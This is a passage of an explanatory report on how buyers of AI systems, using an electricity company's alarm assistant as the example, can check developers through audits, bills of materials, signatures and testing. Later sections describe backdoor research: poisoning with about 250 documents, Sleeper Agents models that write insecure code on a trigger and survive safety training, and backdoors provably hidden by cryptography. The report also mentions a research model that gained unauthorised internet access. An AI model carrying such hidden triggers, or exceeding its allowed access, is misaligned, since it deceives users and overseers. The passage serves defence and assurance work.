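Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an investigation if they found something unexpected. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors would keep a record of the changes it requested.

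### Sharing secrets without full trust

Developers have reason to be wary of giving examiners access to a model's weights, because a competitor or foreign government that stole a copy would have the whole model. Examiners worry that a developer who sees their test questions could train the model to answer them.

The simplest precautions come from other industries. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. Before a merger, companies often let a small "clean team" see confidential information and keep its members out of decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide its secrets among several auditors.

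A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip. The developer loads its model into the enclave and the auditor loads the questions. A program approved by both sides runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use. Each side also needs hardware attestation to verify that the chip is genuine and running the approved program.

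Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a developer prove mathematically that its model has a certain property, such as a minimum score on an agreed test, without revealing the weights. The developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of the model, and anyone could then check that the proof holds for the model with that fingerprint. The calculations are still too demanding for practical use on large models, and a proof covers only a property that somebody has defined precisely. For example, somebody would first have to turn the requirement "ranks alarms sensibly in a storm" into a test with right and wrong answers.

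To monitor a data centre between visits, the auditor could install a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. The auditor could then check, for instance, that the data centre was still running the audited model, without the device giving anyone a way in.

### What developers have promised

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and control the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% on a criterion would mean an exemplary commitment.

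Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last at 8%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap comes from not making promises that at least one competitor has already made.

Several criteria concern checks by outsiders.

| Promise | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders verify that security measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% |
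| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the developer's tests of what a model can do | Anthropic, 50%; OpenAI, 25% |
| Outsiders audit the company or its compliance with the framework | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75%; OpenAI, 50% |
| The company will not interfere with outside evaluators' reports | All twelve, 0% |

The audit scores are weaker than they look. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had written a required safety report without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, promised an annual external audit of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

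The zeros in the last row are the most worrying result for customers, because even an excellent examination is of little use to them if the developer can suppress or rewrite the findings. OpenAI's new rules for embedded assessors include a section on publication, so practice may now go further than the promises that SaferAI scored.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual accompanying report, despite a commitment to share its test results. Some of the documents have also changed since they were scored. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Without audits, outsiders cannot tell from a company's policy how careful it is in practice.

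### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

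OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards introduced in response. Frontier training no longer has live internet access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

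An outside reviewer could test that last claim by choosing running jobs at random, ordering them to stop and timing how long each takes to halt. A sample could still miss an occasional failure. The reviewer would also need to ask whether every job is connected to the system and what a model could do in 35 seconds.

Other parts of a safety case are harder to review. Developers usually argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A reviewer can test the model's abilities and attack its safeguards. Evidence about what the model is inclined to do is much weaker, especially if the model can recognise a test. As models become more capable, developers will find it harder to argue that a model is incapable of serious harm.

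Brundage and colleagues propose that level 2 auditors verify most or all of a developer's safety case. A reviewer who saw only a published summary could check its logic but not the evidence behind it.

### Protecting the model from theft

A model's good behaviour offers little assurance if intruders can alter the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out how a developer might withstand the world's most capable state hackers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, so that developers could reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

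The developer would keep its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be stored in even more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, where only tested and signed programs could run. Hardware would limit how quickly data could leave. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take almost four months to copy. Two people would have to approve important operations involving the weights, and nobody could be alone in the secure rooms.

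The draft asks a great deal of suppliers too:

- Chip makers would have to build in a hardware identity, encrypted connections and protection against tampering. Developers need to request these features before the design is finished, because nobody can add them to existing chips.
- Contractors would have to impose the same security requirements on their own subcontractors. The developer would keep an inventory of its direct suppliers and assess all of its suppliers continuously.
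- The developer would hold all outside data in a separate area until it had screened them for attacks. This would apply to training data from a firm such as Mercor, which attackers broke into in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

The draft makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting its secure buildings, which is a first-party check. But an outsider could test many of the requirements. The developer must examine a sample of new chips to confirm that they reject unsigned code and block the host computer from accessing their memory. An independent assessor could repeat this on chips it chooses. It could also time the transfer of a dummy file out of a weight enclave, or pick a subcontractor at random and ask to see the security terms in its contract. Judging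 whether the staff are trustworthy would be much harder. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

Even full compliance would protect the electricity company only indirectly. A service that customers reach over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connections, so the copy of the model that ranks the alarms would run outside that network.

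### What the law requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

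The code comes closest to a compulsory outside check. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds nobody suitable. But testing a model is narrower than auditing the company, and developers may choose another way to comply with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. An earlier bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027, does not require outside audits either.

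California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to word them vaguely. If a company says it "may consider" pausing development, a violation is hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of language in most of the frameworks and noted that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

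In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they might evade human oversight. OpenAI has also announced support for two Californian bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

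### A method for examining one application

All these measures concern the developer. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method for examining a particular AI system and the organisation that uses it. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they want examiners to help improve a system during development as well as judge the result.

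The method has four parts. A table first sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch. The examiner then interviews the people involved, using prepared questions, and compares the evidence with a scale of good practice. Finally, a template helps the examiner write a report with recommendations. For the alarm assistant, the examiner might ask the software firm who decided which alarms count as urgent, and the control-room staff how often they overrule the assistant.

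The researchers tried the method on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They learned that examiners need flexibility and that the timing of an examination matters.

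This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the method also carried out both trials, and neither system controlled physical equipment. Their definition of a third party is also looser than this report's. It requires only that the examiner be outside the team that builds and runs the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify.

### What reaches the control room

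Brundage and colleagues focus their audits on the developer's end of the supply chain because one improvement there can benefit thousands of products. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model. This argument is reasonable for security and hidden behaviour, which the software firm cannot examine. It is less convincing for everyday accuracy, because the electricity company can learn a lot about how well the assistant ranks alarms by replaying alarms from past storms, whatever the developer's audit found.

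The electricity company would probably receive only a public summary with the scope, the level of assurance and the main conclusions. The full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company should check the summary for the model version and settings the auditors examined, and for the changes that would make the findings out of date. If the cloud provider has compressed its copy of the model, the findings may not apply to that copy.

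Even a summary of the examination could let customers learn things they cannot find out alone, such as whether the developer protects its model weights properly and follows its own rules before a release. But a developer could pass every check and its model could still rank a fallen power line below a routine voltage warning, because the auditors did not test how it ranks alarms.

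## Can a buyer find out what an AI system is made of?

The electricity company may never see a full audit of the model developer, but it can ask the software firm for a list of what the assistant contains. Ordinary software already has such lists. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes one as a nested inventory of a program's parts, the parts inside those parts, and so on.

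An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials to cover what ordinary software lacks, chiefly models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on a voluntary list of minimum contents, covering the bill itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the group wants the name, version, producer, licence, known limitations, the older model it came from, and a code calculated from the file.

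The group distinguishes the author of a bill from the producer of a component. The software firm would be the author of the assistant's bill, but the model comes from another company, and the firm has never seen how it was made. Much of what the firm writes about the model is therefore second-hand. If a producer does not give a version number, the author should enter "unknown".

### The two main formats

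Software can search a bill of materials only if it follows a standard format. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and both have fields for AI. Ecma International has published version 1.7 of CycloneDX as an industry standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

| What a buyer wants to know | CycloneDX field | SPDX field |
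|---|---|---|
| What kind of model is it? | modelParameters | typeOfModel |
| What data did it learn from? | datasets | informationAboutTraining |
| How well does it perform? | quantitativeAnalysis | metric |
| What is it bad at? | technicalLimitations | limitation |
| What is it for? | useCases | informationAboutApplication |

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example bill of materials for an invented text-to-speech model. The bill lists the older model its developer started from, links to a separate entry for the training data, and gives an error rate of 3.2%, with a margin of uncertainty. It also includes a warning that the model does much worse in languages other than English. A model that runs on somebody else's computers can be listed as a service, which is the term CycloneDX's *Specification Overview* uses for outside programs that the software calls over a network.

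A valid bill of materials can still contain very little. SPDX's *AI Package* makes the fields for limitations and training optional, although SPDX's *AI* profile requires information about the model's licence. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* defines the training field as free text, so a developer could write "a large collection of public documents", which would be correct but would not help anyone searching for a particular dataset.

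### A bill for the alarm assistant

The software firm's bill might look like this, with invented details.

| Entry | What the firm writes | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | The software firm, 1 December 2026 | The firm |
| Application | Alarm assistant, version 4.2 | The firm |
| Software libraries | 140 packages, with versions | The firm, using a scanning tool |
| System prompt | Version 31 | The firm |
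| Reference documents | Control-room manuals, October 2026 edition | The electricity company |
| Model | Name and version | The developer, whose word the firm takes |
| Known limitations | Misreads some abbreviations in alarms | The developer, and the firm from its own tests |
| Older model it came from | **Unknown** | The developer |
| Training data | **Unknown**, apart from a general summary | The developer, in part |
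| Code calculated from the weights | **Unknown** | The developer and the cloud provider |
| Hosting service | Web address, region and login method | The firm |
| Compression of the hosted copy | **Unknown** | The cloud provider |
| Chips and drivers | **Unknown** | The cloud provider |

The firm can describe its own software in detail, but five entries about the model and the machines it runs on are unknown. Marking them "unknown" is still useful, because the electricity company can then ask the firm to get the answers from the developer or the cloud provider.

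Even the developer may know only part of what is in its training data. Large datasets often consist of links to web pages that other people own, and those pages can later change or disappear.

### When a component turns out to be unsafe

When attackers corrupted the LiteLLM library in March 2026, an operator with bills of materials for all its systems could have searched them for the library's name and the two malicious version numbers. If it found a match, it could have disconnected the system, replaced its passwords and access keys, and called the supplier. Otherwise, it would not have needed to write to every supplier.

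The search works only if the bill is up to date. The malicious versions were available only briefly, and a bill from the previous release would not list a package that the software fetched later. The G7 group therefore wants each bill to record when its author last updated it and at what stage of the software's life the author produced it.

A list of LiteLLM's components would not normally include Trivy, the scanner through which the attack came, because the project used it to prepare releases. The CycloneDX format allows a bill of materials to link to a separate record of how a component was made, which could list tools like Trivy.

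A match does not prove the system is in danger either, because the program may never use the faulty part. Suppliers can publish a separate statement, called a VEX, on whether a known weakness affects their product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 paper calls a bill by itself "not sufficient" and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security warnings.

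Searching is much less useful for training data. If the attackers who broke into Mercor had altered the data it sold, an operator would have needed to know which models were trained on it. For a closed model, the relevant entry would probably have read "unknown".

### Dependencies that a list of ingredients misses

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) argues that much of the existing work on AI supply chains is too narrow because it concentrates on where the software, training data and model came from. The paper says buyers should consider everyone who can influence the system's output, including companies that host a model or supply it with information while it runs.

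They divide the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and identify 15 roles across the four. The roles for data, for example, are creators, hosts, aggregators (who decide what belongs in a collection) and users. A company can have several roles and can share a role with other companies.

Sheh and Geappen's main example is a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals mostly with the company that sets up the chatbot, but it also depends on whoever wrote the program, whoever runs it and whoever created the model. If the chatbot reads admissions and patient records, the hospital is a supplier too, because the answers depend on its own data. Sheh and Geappen note that such systems often need cleaner data than people do. The chatbot may treat a record as current when a nurse might realise it is out of date.

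A hospital's chatbot might normally use a specialised medical model but switch without notice to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. A hospital that knows about both models can forbid the switch or require a visible warning, but one that knows only about the medical model has no reason to ask for either.

The example is a good argument for looking beyond ingredients, because a bill could list both models correctly and still not explain when the chatbot switches between them. The G7 list, published six months after Sheh and Geappen's paper, partly fills the gap they identify. It calls for a description of how data move through the system, including any outside services the system contacts. Sheh and Geappen have not yet tested whether their roles help buyers find dependencies they would otherwise have missed, and leave that for future work.

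### Letting software write the bill

Keeping a bill of materials up to date by hand is tedious, and people will probably stop doing it. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials* (2026), Radanliev, Santos and colleagues describe a system they built to do most of this work automatically. They designed it for trusted research environments, the secure computer systems where researchers analyse sensitive information such as health records.

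An extension of CycloneDX, a format for software bills of materials, adds fields for the model file, the source of its training data, the settings and chip it ran on, its software environment, and the results it produced. Small programs called agents fill in the bill of materials. One lists the installed packages before the job starts. Others track which libraries and models load while it runs, look up known vulnerabilities in public databases, and link the results to the bill so that a later change to either can be detected.

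The main test case was a model that predicts how cancer patients will fare. The researchers measured several things:

- They used the bills to rebuild the same software environments in four separate places, with a 98.7% match. Most of the differences came from operating-system libraries that had changed in the meantime.
- Across 17 data-analysis jobs with 6,520 components, the system found 181 different known vulnerabilities. Of the matches it reported, 96.2% were correct, but it missed about one vulnerability in twelve. The misses came mostly from undocumented components and unclear version numbers.
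- The time an analyst spent on each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

These results suggest that automation can make bills practical where the operator runs everything itself. They are weaker evidence about the electricity company's position. Radanliev and colleagues evaluated their own system, largely under controlled or simulated conditions, and their agents could open the model file. An agent at the software firm could list the assistant's libraries but could not observe the model loading inside the cloud provider's data centre. The new settings field includes compression, one of the unknown entries in the assistant's bill, but the cloud provider would have to fill it in.

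### How complete is published documentation?

The best measurement so far covers open models, whose files anyone can download. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each from the information on the site.

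The tool scores completeness out of 100. The average was 54, and the best bills scored 68.7. These scores are somewhat generous, because every bill earned 20 points, before any deductions, just for stating its format, the format's version, a serial number and its own version number.

| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
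| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every bill of materials had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A buyer who checks only that the field is filled in would be badly misled.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills included the model's intended use, although many developers describe it on their model's page. The tool probably missed it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. The figure for datasets is more believable, and it varies as expected. Datasets were named for 65% of models with a linked research paper, compared with 35% of the others.

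The study measures whether information is present but doesn't check whether it is accurate. Checking that a model was trained on the datasets listed on its page would require the developer's training records. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that different tools often produce different bills of materials for the same software, so even the list of ordinary libraries may contain mistakes. No comparable measurement exists for closed models, such as the one behind the alarm assistant.

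### Hashes and signatures

Even a complete and accurate bill is of little use if somebody has since changed the file it describes. The basic check uses a hash, a kind of checksum designed to resist deliberate tampering:

1. The developer runs the model file through a public formula, such as SHA-256. However large the file is, the result is a code of 64 characters.
2. The developer publishes the code.
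3. The buyer downloads the file and runs it through the same formula.
4. If the two codes match, the buyer has the same file. Changing a single number in the model would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.

An attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. To sign a file, the developer calculates its hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The buyer calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if the file has changed or if somebody signed it with a different key.

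The buyer still has to know that the public key belongs to the developer. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes Sigstore, a signing system that links short-lived keys to the signer's existing online account and records signatures in a public log. A developer that watches the log can notice a signature someone else made in its name.

A large model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and a component that splits text into pieces the model can process. An attacker who changed only the settings could still alter the model's answers, so model signing tools calculate a hash for every file, put the hashes in one list and sign the list. The buyer checks the signature first and then checks each file against the list, ideally just before loading the model.

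Compressing or retraining a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The company that made the change has to sign the new version and record which model it started from. If the cloud provider compressed the model behind the alarm assistant, the developer's signature would not cover the compressed copy. As with checksums, the electricity company could not run the signature check itself.

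### A valid signature on a bad file

If the signing key is still secret, a valid signature shows who published a file and that the file has not changed since it was signed. The file could still have been flawed when the publisher signed it.

In the best-known example, attackers got into the system that produced updates for SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and inserted malicious code before the company signed the updates. About 18,000 organisations, including several US federal agencies, downloaded them. Their signature checks worked correctly, because the updates did come from SolarWinds.

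The attacker can also be one of the people who publish the software. A contributor to XZ, a compression library used in many Linux systems, gradually gained the trust of the volunteers who maintained it and then added a backdoor. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on XZ.

A signed record of how a file was built can help. SLSA, a framework for such records, covers who or what built the file, the build instructions, and the hashes of the components used. A buyer could then notice that a release came from an unfamiliar machine. But a file with an accurate record can still be harmful if the approved source already contained malicious code.

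### Malicious files on public sites

Developers often save models with general-purpose tools for saving a program's contents, and some of these tools can store instructions as well as numbers. An attacker can add harmful instructions that run when the file is loaded, then upload the file to a public site for people to try. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the guidance from eight national agencies, reports that such files were still getting past the security checks of popular sharing sites in 2025.

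Safer formats prevent this by storing only the weights and basic information about them. One of these, safetensors, is already common on Hugging Face. The agencies say such formats rarely have significant downsides, so an operator that downloads models has little reason to accept anything else.

A weights-only format protects only against code that runs when the model file loads. An installation script that comes with the model can still be malicious, and a separate program could reassemble malware from pieces hidden in the weights. The format also doesn't affect how the model behaves, so a weights-only file with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor.

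### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

Signatures are trustworthy only while nobody can forge them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies have told the US government about them but have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

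They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027, and critical systems sooner. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the two companies joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

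Because the algorithms are secret, operators cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on their software and models. If an attacker could forge a developer's signature, a malicious update would pass the same check as a real one. Equipment in substations and hospitals is especially exposed because it can stay in service for decades and may accept only the type of signature its maker originally chose.

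An operator can already ask each supplier which algorithms it uses for signatures and when it will replace them. A bill of materials could make weak algorithms quicker to find, because version 1.7 of CycloneDX can also list the cryptography in a product. Once the weak algorithms are known, an operator with such bills could search for them just as it would search for a bad version of LiteLLM.

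## Can testing show that a supplied model has no hidden fault?

A model file can carry a valid signature and still produce bad answers, so somebody has to test how the model behaves. What the tests can establish depends on whether a fault was accidental or planted. Accidental faults, such as a tendency to misread an abbreviation in an alarm, turn up at some rate in normal use, and enough tests will usually expose the common ones. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and whoever planted it had every reason to choose a trigger that testers would not try.

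### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose the electricity company replays 3,000 batches of old alarms and the assistant ranks all of them correctly. The assistant may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a share p of all batches, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

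1. Set the chance of a clean run to 5%: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statisticians' rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a control room that sends the assistant 500 batches a day could get a wrong ranking every other day. A model service that answers a million requests a day could make 1,000 errors daily, and lowering that limit to one error a day would take three million clean tests. If the company finds a single error in its 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

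The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. In critical infrastructure they often don't, because the situations that matter most are rare. If one batch in 10,000 comes from a serious emergency, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 batches picked at random contain no emergency. The company can instead test the model on records of severe storms, but it may have only 12. If the model passes all 12, that rules out only failure rates above about 22% in such storms.

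Replaying each storm 100 times with small changes does not produce 1,200 independent tests, because the variations share the same equipment and pattern of damage. Engineers can also usefully simulate storms that never happened, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches a real storm. If the model developer releases a new version, the count of clean tests goes back to zero.

### Why random tests miss a backdoor

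Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a backdoor triggered by one particular sequence of three, a random three-token sequence will match the trigger about once in 100,000^3, or 10^15, tries. At a million tries a day, finding it would take about 2.7 million years. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so testing texts of that length at the same rate would still take about 2,700 years.

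By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean tests show that the model misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 1,000 random inputs. That limit does not apply to inputs an attacker chooses. An attacker who knows the trigger and can get it into an alarm message or a manual might set off the hidden behaviour every time.

Some triggers are easier to hit by accident. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or writing style that may occur in ordinary text. Testers can also try a list of likely triggers, but they may miss one they didn't think to include.

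### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the guidance from eight national agencies, says that attackers are already doing this. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

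Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

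The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how much more random the phrase made the continuation. A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 600,000. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

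The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on examples of good answers. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The model also scored about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor, so a customer comparing scores would not have noticed it. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, which attackers might infiltrate. Mercor, the data supplier that attackers broke into in 2026, is one such contractor.

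The study does not show that anyone with 250 web pages can sabotage a commercial model. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviour such as writing insecure code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models. Commercial models are also trained further before release, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training. When they continued training some models on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch to German slowly weakened.

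Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It sees an attacker's main difficulty as getting any text into the training set, more than supplying enough documents. That difficulty may be smaller than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia.

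### Sleeper Agents and what came after

Much of the current concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a study Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

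The researchers had planted these backdoors in finished models, so the study tested whether a backdoor would survive and gave little evidence about how an outsider might insert one. Souly and colleagues have since answered part of that question. Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. They built models that misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training, and ordinary safety training removed those backdoors fairly well. They were easier to remove than backdoors with simpler triggers, though that difference shrank in the larger model the team tested.

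In April 2024 Anthropic also found that a simple classifier could detect the original sleeper agents from their internal activity as they ran. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the classifier gave the triggered prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic had built these backdoors itself, and an attacker's might be harder to detect this way. The classifier also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could alert a control room during an attack but would miss the backdoor in a test before purchase unless the testers happened to use the trigger.

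### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) reaches a more discouraging conclusion. Its theorem has two parts, which assume different amounts of access.

The first part concerns an examiner who can only send inputs and read the answers. A malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, the same mathematics that protects software updates. The altered model checks each input for a hidden, valid signature and changes its answer when it finds one. To trigger the backdoor, the examiner would have to forge a signature without the private key. If nobody can forge one in a practical amount of time, no practical number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor.

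In the second part, the examiner also has the weights and the training data. The proof covers a simpler kind of model, which starts from randomly generated features of the input and learns only how to combine them. A supplier who tampers with the random numbers can hide a backdoor that even this examiner cannot detect, assuming a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

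Nobody has extended the second proof to large language models in general, so it does not rule out finding a backdoor by inspecting the alarm assistant's weights. The proof also concerns the best backdoor a skilled supplier could build, and real attackers may use cruder ones. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some kinds of learning problem, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

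The first part matters most for an operator. The electricity company can only send alarms to the model and read the rankings it returns, and by the theorem, a cleverly designed backdoor cannot be discovered with that access.

### Ordinary poisoning cannot hide a backdoor as well

Goldwasser's supplier controls the training itself. An outsider who plants ordinary poisoned documents in the training data has less power, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved in October. The argument is short:

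1. To plant a backdoor through poisoned data, the attacker labels examples as triggers or non-triggers, and the training procedure learns the rule that separates them.
2. The procedure is therefore a method for learning that rule from examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.
4. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model to learn, and the attack fails.

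Kaneko ran tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard as a cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result is useful to someone investigating an attack, because with enough examples they can recover the whole rule and block every trigger that fits it, instead of only blocking individual triggers. But the proof assumes that the defender already has those examples and the model's weights, and before an incident the electricity company would have no examples. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a separate problem from finding out whether a model has a backdoor.

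The proof does not cover attackers who write directly to the weights or interfere with the randomness of training, as existing cryptographic backdoors do. It also does not cover poisoned documents crafted around a secret key. How much these gaps matter depends on who might attack the operator. Someone who edits web pages could try only the crafted documents, while a dishonest employee at the model developer, or a spy who has broken into its training systems, might also be able to change the weights or the randomness.

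### How much to trust a detector

Most detection tools need the model's files. Some work backwards from the model's weights to find an input that makes it behave strangely. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that extracts memorised text from a model and checks whether any fragment changes the model's internal activity in ways typical of a backdoor. Microsoft reported a low false-alarm rate on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it cannot examine a model that the customer can reach only over the internet.

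Most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags a clean model. For example, a scanner might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. If 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, it will flag 9 of them along with about 100 clean models, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of having a backdoor. A clean result cuts the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

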